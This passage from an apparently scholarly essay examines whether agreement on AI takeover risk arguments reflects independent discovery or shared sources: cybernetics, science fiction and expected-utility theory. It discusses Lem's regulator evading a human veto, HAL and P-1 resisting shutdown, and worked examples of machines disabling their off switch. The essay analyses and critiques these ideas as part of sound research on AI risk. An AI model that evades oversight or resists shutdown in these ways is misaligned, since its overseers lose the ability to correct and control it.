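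Up to this point Lem was openly following Wiener. He wrote that these were precisely the consequences Wiener had in mind in a chapter of the new edition of *Cybernetics*. The bankrupting steel mill also closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory.

Lem then imagined a more powerful regulator, put in charge of all the others and told to keep the standard of living steady. It detects that the population is growing too fast. It has also received information about a harmless chemical that reduces fertility, so it decides to put the chemical in the drinking water. Its designers foresaw this sort of thing and programmed it to publish every change it intends to make. A committee of people with the power to veto its plans vetoes this one.

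The regulator keeps looking for ways to hold the standard of living steady, and eventually finds a statistical link between slower population growth and a medicine that prevents tooth decay. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that is harmless by itself but lowers fertility when combined with another mutation, which a popular baldness remedy has already spread among men. The regulator tells the committee about the link, and the committee tests the tooth medicine on animals. Because the animals don't take the baldness remedy, the medicine appears safe. The regulator then promotes it, using the one route that nobody knew how to block, and the birth rate falls. The regulator has hidden nothing, since it has no information about genes.

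With or without Lem's biology, the problem arises whenever a machine searches many possible means to an end and people veto those they recognise as harmful. The means that remain will include harmful ones that people don't recognise, and the harder the machine searches, the more of these it will find. Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine too late to stop it. In Lem's case, people have a working veto and enough time to use it, but they can't tell when to use it, and using it too often throws society into chaos.

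Lem's argument supports (3) and (5), and it includes a claim similar to (4). The regulator doesn't protect itself or gather resources, but it gets around people who obstruct it, and it would do so whether its target was the standard of living or the price of coal. Lem called this a reduction to absurdity of the idea of a ruling machine, which he thought "possible yet undesirable", and did not present it as a forecast. He concluded that people should use such devices to study society and keep the decisions for themselves.

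Lem's translator, Joanna Zylinska, writes in her introduction to the *Summa* that cybernetics provides the framework of the whole book. So Lem did not independently discover the danger of badly chosen purposes. He is more like the philosopher who read the argument in Bostrom and looked for a mistake in it. His agreement is stronger evidence than a disciple's because he rejected the part about rebellious machines, kept the part about purposes, and found a difficulty with the obvious remedy.

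### China after 2015

Chinese versions of the argument from 2015 onward may not be independent, because a popular American blog post could have influenced them. In January 2015 the American writer Tim Urban published a long post about the road to superintelligence. Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), reports that a Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging service WeChat, under a title describing it as the strongest argument that AI was reaching the singularity. The post ended by comparing the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival on Earth of an all-powerful god who might or might not be kind. Wang, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the post mixed scientific fantasy with hand-drawn charts not based on real data. He traced its ideas to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to Vinge. A Chinese translation of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*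 came out the same year.

Other Western books spread in the same way. In July 2017 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Beijing that inorganic beings would eventually replace organic ones. Within two weeks the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报 2017) printed a reply by the scholar Yu Hai, who said the prediction made sense only if the inorganic beings were conscious.

When the philosopher Zhao Tingyang published his essay on the risks of superintelligence in 2018, he was joining a discussion that Chinese readers already knew. Ding translated the essay into English in *The Bostrom of China?*, a title that shows how easily a Western reader could compare Zhao to Bostrom. But the resemblance doesn't establish whether Zhao took his argument from Bostrom.

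*人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"; 韩 2019), by the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa, is a clearer case of the broad conclusion. Han writes that further progress may produce a superintelligence that far exceeds people in every intellectual respect, and that people would then risk being dominated, enslaved or even eliminated. Here the risk follows directly from the gap in intelligence, as it does for the few speakers in *Why They Disagree* who leave out the machines' goals. Han, who is not a pessimist, argues that people have always improved their own intellects while building better tools, and that they must now deliberately direct their own evolution.

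Engineers have given more detail. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (刘, 张 2021) name three sources of danger: people can't interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an autonomous consciousness would be uncontrollable. They propose assessing a system's abilities, motives and behaviour separately, and strictly limiting its basic values during development. For systems in use, they recommend "motivation selection" and giving the machine human values.

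The term "motivation selection" probably comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it names one of his two main ways of controlling a machine, the other being to limit what it can do. Engineers might separately decide that a machine's motives matter, but they would be unlikely to choose the same technical term for shaping them. The point about consciousness doesn't come from Bostrom, since his argument works equally well for a machine that experiences nothing. Liu and colleagues seem to have added it themselves or taken it from the Chinese discussion, where Yu Hai had also made consciousness the deciding question.

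A Marxist argument owes less to these books. Yuan (袁), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial Intelligence: To Rule or to Serve Human Beings?"), argues that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people use it, which in turn depends on a society's mode of production. A reader of Marx could have made much the same argument about the power loom. Yuan's view is surprisingly close to that of Dubarle, a friar who wrote about seventy years earlier and also feared what the owners of a machine would do with it. The two started from very different premises, so their agreement is better evidence of independent discovery than anything in the paragraphs above, but they agree about power among people.

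More recently, Yang (杨 2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Thesis of AI"), argues against the idea that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of one smooth development. Yang sees breaks between them, for example when a tool becomes an agent. This is a real objection to inferring claim (1) directly from today's machines. But it still relies on borrowed vocabulary, since Urban's post had used the same three stages to organise its argument ten years earlier.

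Surveys can't settle whether thinkers reached the idea on their own. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) asked people in China both questions. The answers show what the public thinks, but the questionnaire introduced the idea to anyone who hadn't already met it.

### The mechanism or the fear?

The table below has the same form as the one for English-language thinkers. It leaves out Zhao because a resemblance to Bostrom isn't enough to establish which claims Zhao made.

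| Thinker | Claims made | Known sources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubarle (1948) | Part of (1); a version of (5) in which the state has control | Wiener, von Neumann, Couffignal | Low for the machines, fairly high for the governing machine |
| Lem (1964) | (1), (3), (5), a relative of (4) | Wiener, Ashby, Beer | Low for (3), high for evading a veto |
| Kalfon (1980) | A version of (5) in which officials hide behind machines | Perhaps Dubarle | Unknown |
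| Han (2019) | (1), (5) | Unclear | Unknown |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | (1), (3), (5) | Probably Bostrom | Low for (3) |
| Yuan | None; the risk comes from people's use of AI | Marx | High, but for a different argument |

No one in this table made all five claims. Several writers in the English table did, though by then they were reading one another. None of the thinkers here described an intelligence explosion, and Lem, who came closest, expected limits to growth. There is also no one comparable to Butler, who thought of machines taking control before he could have read about it. The clearest addition is Lem's account of how a regulator might evade its supervisors, which none of the English-language writers before him had given.

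Nearly all the thinkers in the two tables agree that people could lose control of their own affairs to machines, but they agree much less about how. The English-language writers already had three different reasons, and Lem took up one of them, Wiener's concern that a machine's purpose could be badly set. Dubarle and Yuan worry about whoever owns the machine, and Han worries about superior intelligence itself.

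Suppose three neighbours all say that the old bridge will collapse, but one cites rust, another the river washing away the foundations, and the third heavy lorries. We might well become more worried. But only one neighbour gives each reason, and if we learn that none of them has inspected anything, we may wonder whether people in this village have always told stories about the bridge.

Most of the agreement about machines is of this kind. It gives some support to the broad conclusion but little to the specific reasoning from (1) to (5), which premise C of the rediscovery argument concerns. The only mechanism that several people in both tables share is the badly chosen purpose, and all of them had either read Wiener or could easily have got the idea from someone who had.

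Some of them also reject one another's reasons. Kalfon, in remarking that machines can't machinate, denied that they have aims of their own. Lem dismissed the machine revolt as a medieval superstition. Yuan would presumably say that Han is worrying about the wrong thing. If we list all of them as people who discovered the danger of AI, we count some who reject a premise as supporting the argument that uses it.

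### Was cybernetics a truth-linked cause?

Would cybernetics have persuaded Wiener's readers just as well if the claims had been false?

It probably wouldn't have for a modest version of claim (3). Cybernetics predicts how devices behave. For example, it predicts that a controller that reacts too strongly will overshoot by more and more, and that a controller will act on what its sensor measures even when the sensor is in the wrong place. Engineers could check these predictions on gun directors and furnaces. If machines had done what their owners meant rather than what they were set to do, engineers would have noticed, and Wiener would have had a hard time convincing anyone of the opposite. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that in some fifteen years cybernetics had stopped being merely a program for the future, and that unemployment due to automation was no longer conjectural.

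Claim (1) is different, because thermostats would work equally well even if no machine could ever match a person in general ability. The success of cybernetics may have made people more willing to believe that one could, but it would have had that effect whether or not such a machine was possible.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives each claim a 20 percent chance, or odds of 0.25. Suppose also that cybernetics would have succeeded with probability 0.9 if machines pursue their targets as set, and 0.1 if they don't. Its success then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises her confidence in that claim to 69 percent. If the probabilities for claim (1) are 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is about 1.1 and her confidence rises only to 22 percent. If Dubarle, Lem and a hundred others believe these claims only because cybernetics impressed them, learning of their belief shouldn't change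 her confidence in either claim any further.

Cybernetics was also a fashion, and people who follow a fashion can pick up untested beliefs. Triclot argues that Dubarle's governing machine reflected the way French designers thought about computers. Couffignal had visited the American projects and come home convinced that they were taking the wrong approach. He wanted a machine organised like an office of clerks, which would not need a large electronic memory. Someone who imagines a machine replacing an office can easily imagine one replacing a government. But Couffignal's design failed and his project stopped in 1952, so working machines had not confirmed whatever Dubarle took from it.

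The same goes for the step that matters most for claim (5), from a regulator that runs a furnace to one that runs a country. Engineers had built furnace regulators and could show that they worked, but nobody had put a regulator in charge of a country. Dubarle and Lem each imagined one by extrapolating from the same few small machines.

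## Could shared stories explain the agreement?

Dubarle and Lem had seen machines that aimed guns and played games, but they had to imagine more capable ones. People who imagine such machines usually draw on stories they grew up with, including tales of creations that turn on their makers, such as the golem of Jewish legend or the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). If those tales made the danger seem plausible, people who had never read one another's work might all find the AI risk argument convincing, whether or not it is sound.

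### How far the stories travelled

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", spread quickly. An amateur company in the Czech town of Hradec Králové first performed it on 2 January 1921, and the National Theatre in Prague opened a production three weeks later. iTradeNews' *Robot, the most famous Czech, celebrates 100 years* lists stagings in Aachen in 1921, in Warsaw, Belgrade and New York in 1922, in London, Vienna, Berlin and Zurich in 1923, and in Paris and Tokyo in 1924. Casas Cortada and Pešek (2026) describe a Catalan version that reached Barcelona only in January 1928. By the time Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about machines, an educated person in much of Europe, in the United States or in Japan could easily have heard of robots that exterminate people.

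This shows that the story was available, but not that it persuaded anyone. The people who thought the danger absurd had also heard of robots, so the play can't explain why some accepted the idea and others didn't. The New York producers, in a note reproduced in Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022), credited the play's welcome partly to "the novelty of its idea". Producers like to advertise novelty, but they probably wouldn't have used the word if everybody in the audience had known the plot since childhood.

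Folklore is much older, and Wiener used it. In his 1960 paper he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. His next example was the bottle factory. He used "The Monkey's Paw" to make the same point, that magic grants wishes literally.

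Wiener used a fairy tale to explain claim (3), that machines' goals may not be the ones people want, but he didn't necessarily get the claim from it. He had worked on gun directors and could have learned it there. His readers, though, could have accepted his bottle factory example without knowing anything about feedback, because they already knew the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom.

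In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal 2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
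| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

Only the last fear is clearly the one in the AI risk argument. Someone who knew these works well could just as easily have come away worrying about loneliness. The survey also counts fiction and non-fiction together, so it is not designed to show that fiction shaped serious opinion. The oldest story, which Cave and Dihal (2018) trace to the *Iliad* in *The automaton chronicles*, is cheerful. In it, the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who help him at his forge and give him no trouble.

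If shared stories explain the agreement, people who grew up with different stories should agree less. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, makes this easier to check because it has chapters on many places, including China, India, Japan, Russia, Africa and Latin America. Japan is the usual example of a country with friendlier robots, because its best-known one, Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, is a hero who protects people. But *R.U.R.* played in Tokyo in 1924, and Japan has had Hollywood's films ever since, so it can't be treated as a country without frightening robot stories.

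We also have accounts of how fiction may have influenced individual researchers. Turing's mother thought *Erewhon* might have set him thinking about intelligent machines. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he was eight. In *Learning about the Future from 2001* (2018), he says that people like him, influenced to some degree by the film, built part of the technology that followed. The film is about a computer that kills people, yet it made him want to build computers, which suggests that people can become interested in a subject through fiction without accepting the story's moral.

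### What the robots wanted

Scribes reveal their sources when they copy mistakes. Similarly, if thinkers got the AI risk argument from stories, we might expect their versions to include details from the stories that the argument doesn't need.

The robots in Čapek's play R.U.R. are living things made in a factory, and at first they have no feelings. Taylor and Dorin recount that the robots come to despise their masters after a scientist experiments with giving them pain and irritability. A theatregoer who took the play as a theory of machine danger would conclude that robots are safe as long as nobody gives them feelings. That is nearly the opposite of the AI risk argument, in which a machine with no feelings can be dangerous because it is good at pursuing the wrong goal.

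Later films also gave machines human motives. Michigan Public (2023) points out that Jules Verne and H. G. Wells invented all sorts of devices without considering that a device might want to do things on its own. HAL, the computer in *2001*, made that idea familiar to the public in 1968, and within two years the computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* wanted to take over the world.

Dihal argues that imagined machines so often disobey because the humanlike qualities they need for the tasks we hope they will do would also give them the autonomy to refuse. A robot nanny that can judge when a child needs help can also judge that the parents are wrong. This is a real reason, and storytellers in several countries might have thought of it separately. But it concerns machines that choose to disobey, and Wiener's broom does as it is told.

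Turing, Wiener and Good leave out the machines' hatred of people, as does Butler, whose machines advance because people profit from improving them. Machine consciousness appears more often, for example in Yu Hai and in Liu and colleagues. They may have taken the idea from films, but its appearance is weak evidence of that, since philosophers have long argued about conscious machines independently of films.

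### Who advised whom on *2001*

Stories and arguments can also share a feature because the storyteller consulted a scientist. Stanley Kubrick sought advice from I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, while making *2001*. HAL, the ship's computer, kills most of the crew after learning that two of them plan to disconnect it.

Good can't have taken the intelligence explosion from this film, because he had described it in 1959. It is less clear whether Kubrick took anything from Good. A library blog at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, says that HAL "presumably owed much" to him, which is a guess. Kubrick's memos suggest he wanted more modest help. One from September 1965, in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, asks for someone to advise on "dialogue and jargon". The following August, he was worrying about whether IBM, which was helping with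 the film, knew that "a psychotic computer" was one of its main themes.

Minsky's recollections fit the memos. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he says Kubrick came to find out about computer graphics and later asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him their voices would be very good but they probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky adds that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL. Discover counts HAL among those Minsky influenced, but he probably influenced only the background and not the murders.

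So the scientists did influence the film, though perhaps not on the point that matters here. The film may also have influenced Good. In 1970 he discussed a machine that arranges never to be switched off, two years after audiences saw HAL try to prevent its own shutdown. Turing had already mentioned switching off the power in 1951, so Good didn't need the film to raise the question, but he had worked on the film and could hardly have forgotten it.

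Shared influences are hard to rule out in other cases too. *AI Risk & Opportunity* pairs two works from 1966. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, the superpowers race to build intelligent computers, and one of the machines takes control of the planet. In a non-fiction work, a writer named Cade argued that any nation led by such a machine would dominate the rest, so every major nation would have to surrender control to a machine or be ruled by a nation that had. Neither writer needs to have copied the other, because both could have drawn on the arms race that was in the newspapers at the time.

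The intelligence explosion appeared in fiction well before Good wrote about it. Taylor and Dorin found machines that design their own successors in S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) and in two stories by John W. Campbell. In the first, from 1932, machines facing an alien invasion design a superintelligent machine, which leads to still more advanced ones. In the second, from 1935, a people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. It ends up looking after them so well that they become stupid and worship it, and it leaves for their own good. The premise is claim (2), though the ending is Campbell's own. Good's independence on (2) looked fairly high when Turing and von Neumann were the only likely sources, but a reader of American magazines could have met the idea in the 1930s, so it now looks lower.

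### Stories that contain an argument

Some stories describe a specific way AI could go wrong, as well as setting a mood. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor who has seen a terrible war builds robots to follow a single rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots hate nobody and want nothing for themselves, but in following the rule they take over driving, cooking and nearly everything else people do, because people might get hurt doing it. They count unhappiness as a harm too, so they drug people who object or operate on their brains.

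The reasoning here is close to (3) and (5). "Harm" was meant to stand for something people care about, but it left out other things they care about, such as doing anything for themselves, and the robots were powerful enough to prevent harm by taking those other things away. Readers can miss that the story also needs the inventor to have built the robots so that nobody, including him, can change the rule, since otherwise he could have corrected his mistake in the first week.

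The story came out a year before *Cybernetics*, so Williamson didn't get the idea from there. Isaac Asimov had published his laws of robotics in the same magazine in 1942, and the first of them forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm. Williamson's rule reads like a reply to Asimov's laws. He also recalled that the story grew out of the mood after the atomic bomb, when well-meant inventions suddenly looked dangerous. But neither source gave him the step from a benevolent rule to a ruinous result, and he took that step before Wiener published anything about bottle factories. He should count as a separate origin for claim (3), even though he presented it as fiction.

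The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a physicist by training, described a different danger in "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor releases a crab-shaped machine that can only gather metal and build copies of itself on an island stocked with metal. The copies vary slightly. When the loose metal runs out, the crabs take one another apart, and the bigger and stronger ones survive. This delights the inventor, who hopes natural selection will produce a weapon for him. In the end, a crab kills him for the metal in his teeth.

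The crabs can't plan, and nobody gave them a goal of acquiring more resources than copying requires. They become ruthless because the less ruthless ones are taken apart for parts. This argument resembles claim (4), but it relies on selection, like the argument in the paper Alfred Marshall read to his debating club, so it would hold even if Bostrom were wrong about how intelligent agents reason. However, it applies only to machines that copy themselves with inherited variations, and few machines do. Dneprov also wasn't cut off from the other thinkers. He could draw on Darwin, and a Russian translation of *Cybernetics* appeared in the year of his story.

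Authors decide how their stories end, so a story can't show that an outcome is likely. At best it shows that a rule permits an outcome its designer overlooked. Lem's regulator example also shows only this. We wouldn't ignore Lem's argument because he also wrote novels, and it would be odd to discount Williamson's because he presented it as a story.

### Which claims could fiction explain?

Fiction could most easily explain belief in (1) and (5). A story about dangerous machines takes (1) as its premise and (5) as its climax, and the author doesn't have to argue for either. The popularity of such stories is also only weak evidence for these claims, because readers like stories in which things go wrong, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stories of machine disaster would be popular with probability 0.95 if machines are in fact dangerous and 0.9 if they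 aren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so learning that the stories are popular would raise a reader's confidence that machines are dangerous from 20 percent to 21.

Fiction could also explain (2), at least for people who read Campbell or his imitators. It explains why people find (3) easy to accept, since they have known from childhood that wishes go wrong. But the engineers among them had other grounds for (3), because they had seen controllers act on a badly placed sensor.

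Claim (4), that very different goals make the same means useful, is the hardest to get from a story, because a story usually has one machine with one goal. Most fictional machines also want to live simply because they resemble people. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a program that spreads from computer to computer, comes closest to being an exception. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the program works out how to improve its own intelligence, seeks resources, and learns to fake its death so that it can grow in secret. Someone could have generalised from P-1, but the plot of a novel requires its villain to survive, so a careful reader would want another reason to think that real machines would try to. Omohundro and Bostrom gave an argument for the general claim.

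That applies to people who can state the claim. But the AI experts who agreed that advanced systems would develop drives to preserve themselves might well have been thinking of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Familiarity with these stories might instead have made people dismiss the risk. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes, as one reason not to worry, that the danger sounds too much like fiction to be plausible. A former student of Yoshua Bengio's remembers him saying, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, that people were alarmed because they read too much science fiction. Bengio later signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Until college, the student himself thought AI was pure science fiction and didn't know that anyone researched it.

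The argument's resemblance to these stories is no better a reason to reject it than to accept it. If people would tell them whether or not machines were dangerous, the stories are not evidence either way. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and experiments with uranium settled whether he was right. Vivid ideas get repeated more than dull ones, so it is reasonable to discount the number of people who repeat one, but that is a reason to judge the argument on its merits.

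The two effects change the value of people's opinions in different ways. In the earlier worked example, a thinker accepted the argument with probability 0.6 if it was sound and 0.3 if it wasn't. Suppose fiction makes the idea feel natural and so halves the chance that anyone rejects it. The probabilities of acceptance become 0.8 and 0.65. Now suppose instead that fiction makes the idea embarrassing and so halves the chance that anyone accepts it. The probabilities of acceptance become 0.3 and 0.15. An opinion with a likelihood ratio below 1 counts against the argument.

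| Effect of fiction | Ratio if someone accepts | Ratio if someone rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.57 |
| Makes the idea feel natural | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Makes the idea embarrassing | 2 | 0.82 |

If stories about AI made people credulous, their acceptance of the risk arguments is weak evidence for those arguments, but their rejection is still as strong evidence against them as it would otherwise be. If the stories instead made people embarrassed to agree, rejections lose most of their value as evidence.

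The two effects have probably influenced different people. Filmgoers who never had to defend the idea could enjoy believing it. Researchers had reputations to lose, and embarrassment may have kept some of them from considering the question at all. When Bengio's student joined the Montreal laboratory in 2013, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. The last was true of most of them.

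## Could a shared picture of the rational agent explain the agreement?

Claim (4), that very different goals make the same means useful, is the hardest to explain by the influence of stories. But Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued for it most explicitly, shared a picture of the rational agent that comes from economics. If everyone who reasons from this picture infers the same danger, their agreement may reflect the picture's assumptions more than how machines would behave.

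### A number for every outcome

In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theory required a way to measure how much a player wants each result, so they considered someone who chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two options. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. Some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good to her as getting coffee for certain. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee when the gambles are otherwise the same.

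Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that we can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the highest average. For any act, the average is:

expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome if she performs the act, and each u is the utility of that outcome. Someone who chooses this way is an expected-utility agent. She needn't do any arithmetic or want anything in particular, so a saint and a murderer can both meet the conditions. The picture fits well with the orthogonality thesis because it separates what an agent wants from how well she pursues it.

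Economists took up the theory after the war, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to people who must supply their own probabilities. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used game theory to think about nuclear war, treating each superpower as a player. In the 1950s Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, worked out how an agent should make a series of choices when each one affects the next. Reinforcement learning still relies on his methods.

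Not all AI researchers accepted the picture. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, thought that people and programs usually can't find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. He called this "satisficing". But in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook around rational agents, and it became the standard introduction to AI. A researcher who had never heard of Good or Bostrom could easily have learned the picture from it as a student.

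### Two goals and an off switch

Imagine two machines that people plan to switch off tonight. One wants somebody to prove a certain theorem, and the other wants a town's streets to be clean. Each gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, so its expected utility is just the probability of success. (The numbers are invented.)

| Goal | Chance of success if it stays on | Chance if it goes off | Gain from staying on |
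|---|---|---|---|
| A proof of the theorem | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Clean streets | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If disabling the switch has no downside, both machines will do it, even though neither fears death and their goals are unrelated. This is a simple example of claim (4).

Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have tendencies like this, which he called drives, unless something counteracted them. He started from systems that pursue goals and argued that they would want to improve themselves and express their goals as a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), published on his website, gives the reason for the utility function. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers will sometimes have to choose between them, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other.

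Omohundro thought that once the machine had a utility function, it would protect that function from modification, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. It would also protect whatever measures its success and try to avoid being harmed. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

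In 2012 Bostrom made a similar argument, listing five useful means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, thinking better, having better technology and gaining resources. He defined intelligence as skill at fitting means to ends, which is much the same picture without the formula, but some of his examples need the formula too. His machine keeps recounting its 32 paperclips because a maximiser will use any free resource to make a mistake less likely, whereas a satisficing machine would stop when it was sure enough.

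### Thirty pupils and one set of axioms

Suppose a teacher gives thirty pupils Euclid's axioms, and all thirty prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. We can be confident that the theorem follows from the axioms. But the pupils haven't given us thirty pieces of evidence that the axioms are true of physical space, because none of them has measured anything.

Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell may agree because they share a starting assumption. Each started from an agent that maximises expected utility and concluded that it would resist being switched off. Their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but the conclusion may not apply to real machines if they won't be such agents.

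A reader might think the derivation has a 50 percent chance of being correct and the picture a 40 percent chance of fitting future machines. If these are independent, the chance that both hold is 20 percent. Learning that many others have repeated the derivation could make her certain it is correct, but this would raise the chance that both hold to only 40 percent.

A weakness of this explanation is that not everyone who uses the picture finds the danger. Dmitri Gallow, a leading critic of claim (4), uses it too. When a reader questioned his assumptions about rationality, Gallow answered, "It's just standard expected utility theory." If the picture were enough to produce the conclusion, he should have reached it as well, so the people who accept (4) must be adding something.

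### Ambition, capitalism and the West

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a dominant male onto the idea of intelligence. In his view, humans desire status because our intelligence evolved in competition with other people, but a machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

Pinker is right about intelligence, but his opponents agree with him. Yudkowsky describes a huge map of possible minds, with all humans in one tiny circle, to discourage people from expecting machines to be like us. The machine whose goal is clean streets does not seek status either.

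People can still attribute human desires to an agent in less obvious ways. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers the suggestion that a superintelligence would seek resources because getting them would cost it so little. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the costs are low is assuming something about its desires.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the added ingredient is capitalism. In a 2017 essay, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang said that technology companies already pursue growth this way, and suggested that when their founders imagine superintelligence, they are really imagining their own businesses.

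He may well be right about why the example appeals to them. But if companies that sell very different things all seek money and influence, they look more like an instance of claim (4) than a reason to doubt it. They are an imperfect instance, though, because the people who run companies often want money and influence for themselves, and we can't easily tell how much of a company's behaviour comes from its pursuit of profit.

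Others think the picture is culturally Western. The philosopher Stephen Cave argued in 2017 that Western thinkers have long used intelligence to justify ruling over other people, and that anyone who believes the cleverest should rule has a special reason to fear cleverer machines. The technologist Sabelo Mhlambi contrasted the rational individual with the southern African idea of ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through other people. On that view, it is strange to model a mind as an agent whose desires are fixed before it meets anybody.

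These objections are a good reason not to count an engineer in Beijing who learned AI from Russell and Norvig as an independent source from another culture. They are a weaker reason to think the rational-agent picture is wrong about machines, because if a training method produces maximisers, it will do so in any culture.

### What the power theorems prove

The charge of projection led some researchers to look for a proof. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of an agent's surroundings, without any humanlike instinct. They assume an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each one, and always finds the best possible plan. They define its power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward functions.

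The main idea is to keep the states fixed and shuffle the rewards among them. Suppose an agent can spend the rest of time switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. These states get rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent should avoid being switched off. If there were 1,000 other places to stay, the agent should avoid being switched off in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments.

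Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. In Pac-Man, for example, suppose the player will run into a ghost and die if it goes left. Going right then tends to be better for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, because the player can do more if it is alive.

They acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal plans in finite, fully observable environments, and that real systems rarely find the optimal plan in a complicated environment. They only conjecture that agents following optimal plans would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also count every shuffling of a reward function equally, although designers usually try to choose a good one.

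Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting tells us much. He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never escape. If Dreamland has 9,000 states and there are 1,000 places to stay outside it, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in 90 percent of the shufflings. The same reasoning that made the agent avoid the off switch would then imply that we could make it harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

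One could answer that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but it undermines the original argument. If 9,000 states can count as one, the number of states outside the off switch doesn't show how likely the agent is to avoid it.

He also questions whether the agent could easily have had the shuffled goals. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become one. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

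A machine might be in the same position if its training reliably gives it decent values. Claim (3) is about whether training can do this, and the theorems don't help settle it because they don't explain how an agent gets its goals.

### When is power worth the cost?

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he would rather spend his time on other things than on trying to become a billionaire. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

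Suppose both machines in the earlier example dislike disobeying people, and disobeying lowers each one's utility by 0.45. The machine that wants a proof still disables the switch, since it gains 0.5 by doing so. Staying on is also useful to the machine that wants clean streets, but it would gain only 0.4, so it lets people switch it off.

Thorstad adds that a machine that fights for power would be catastrophic only if it sought so much that its success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to take over the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

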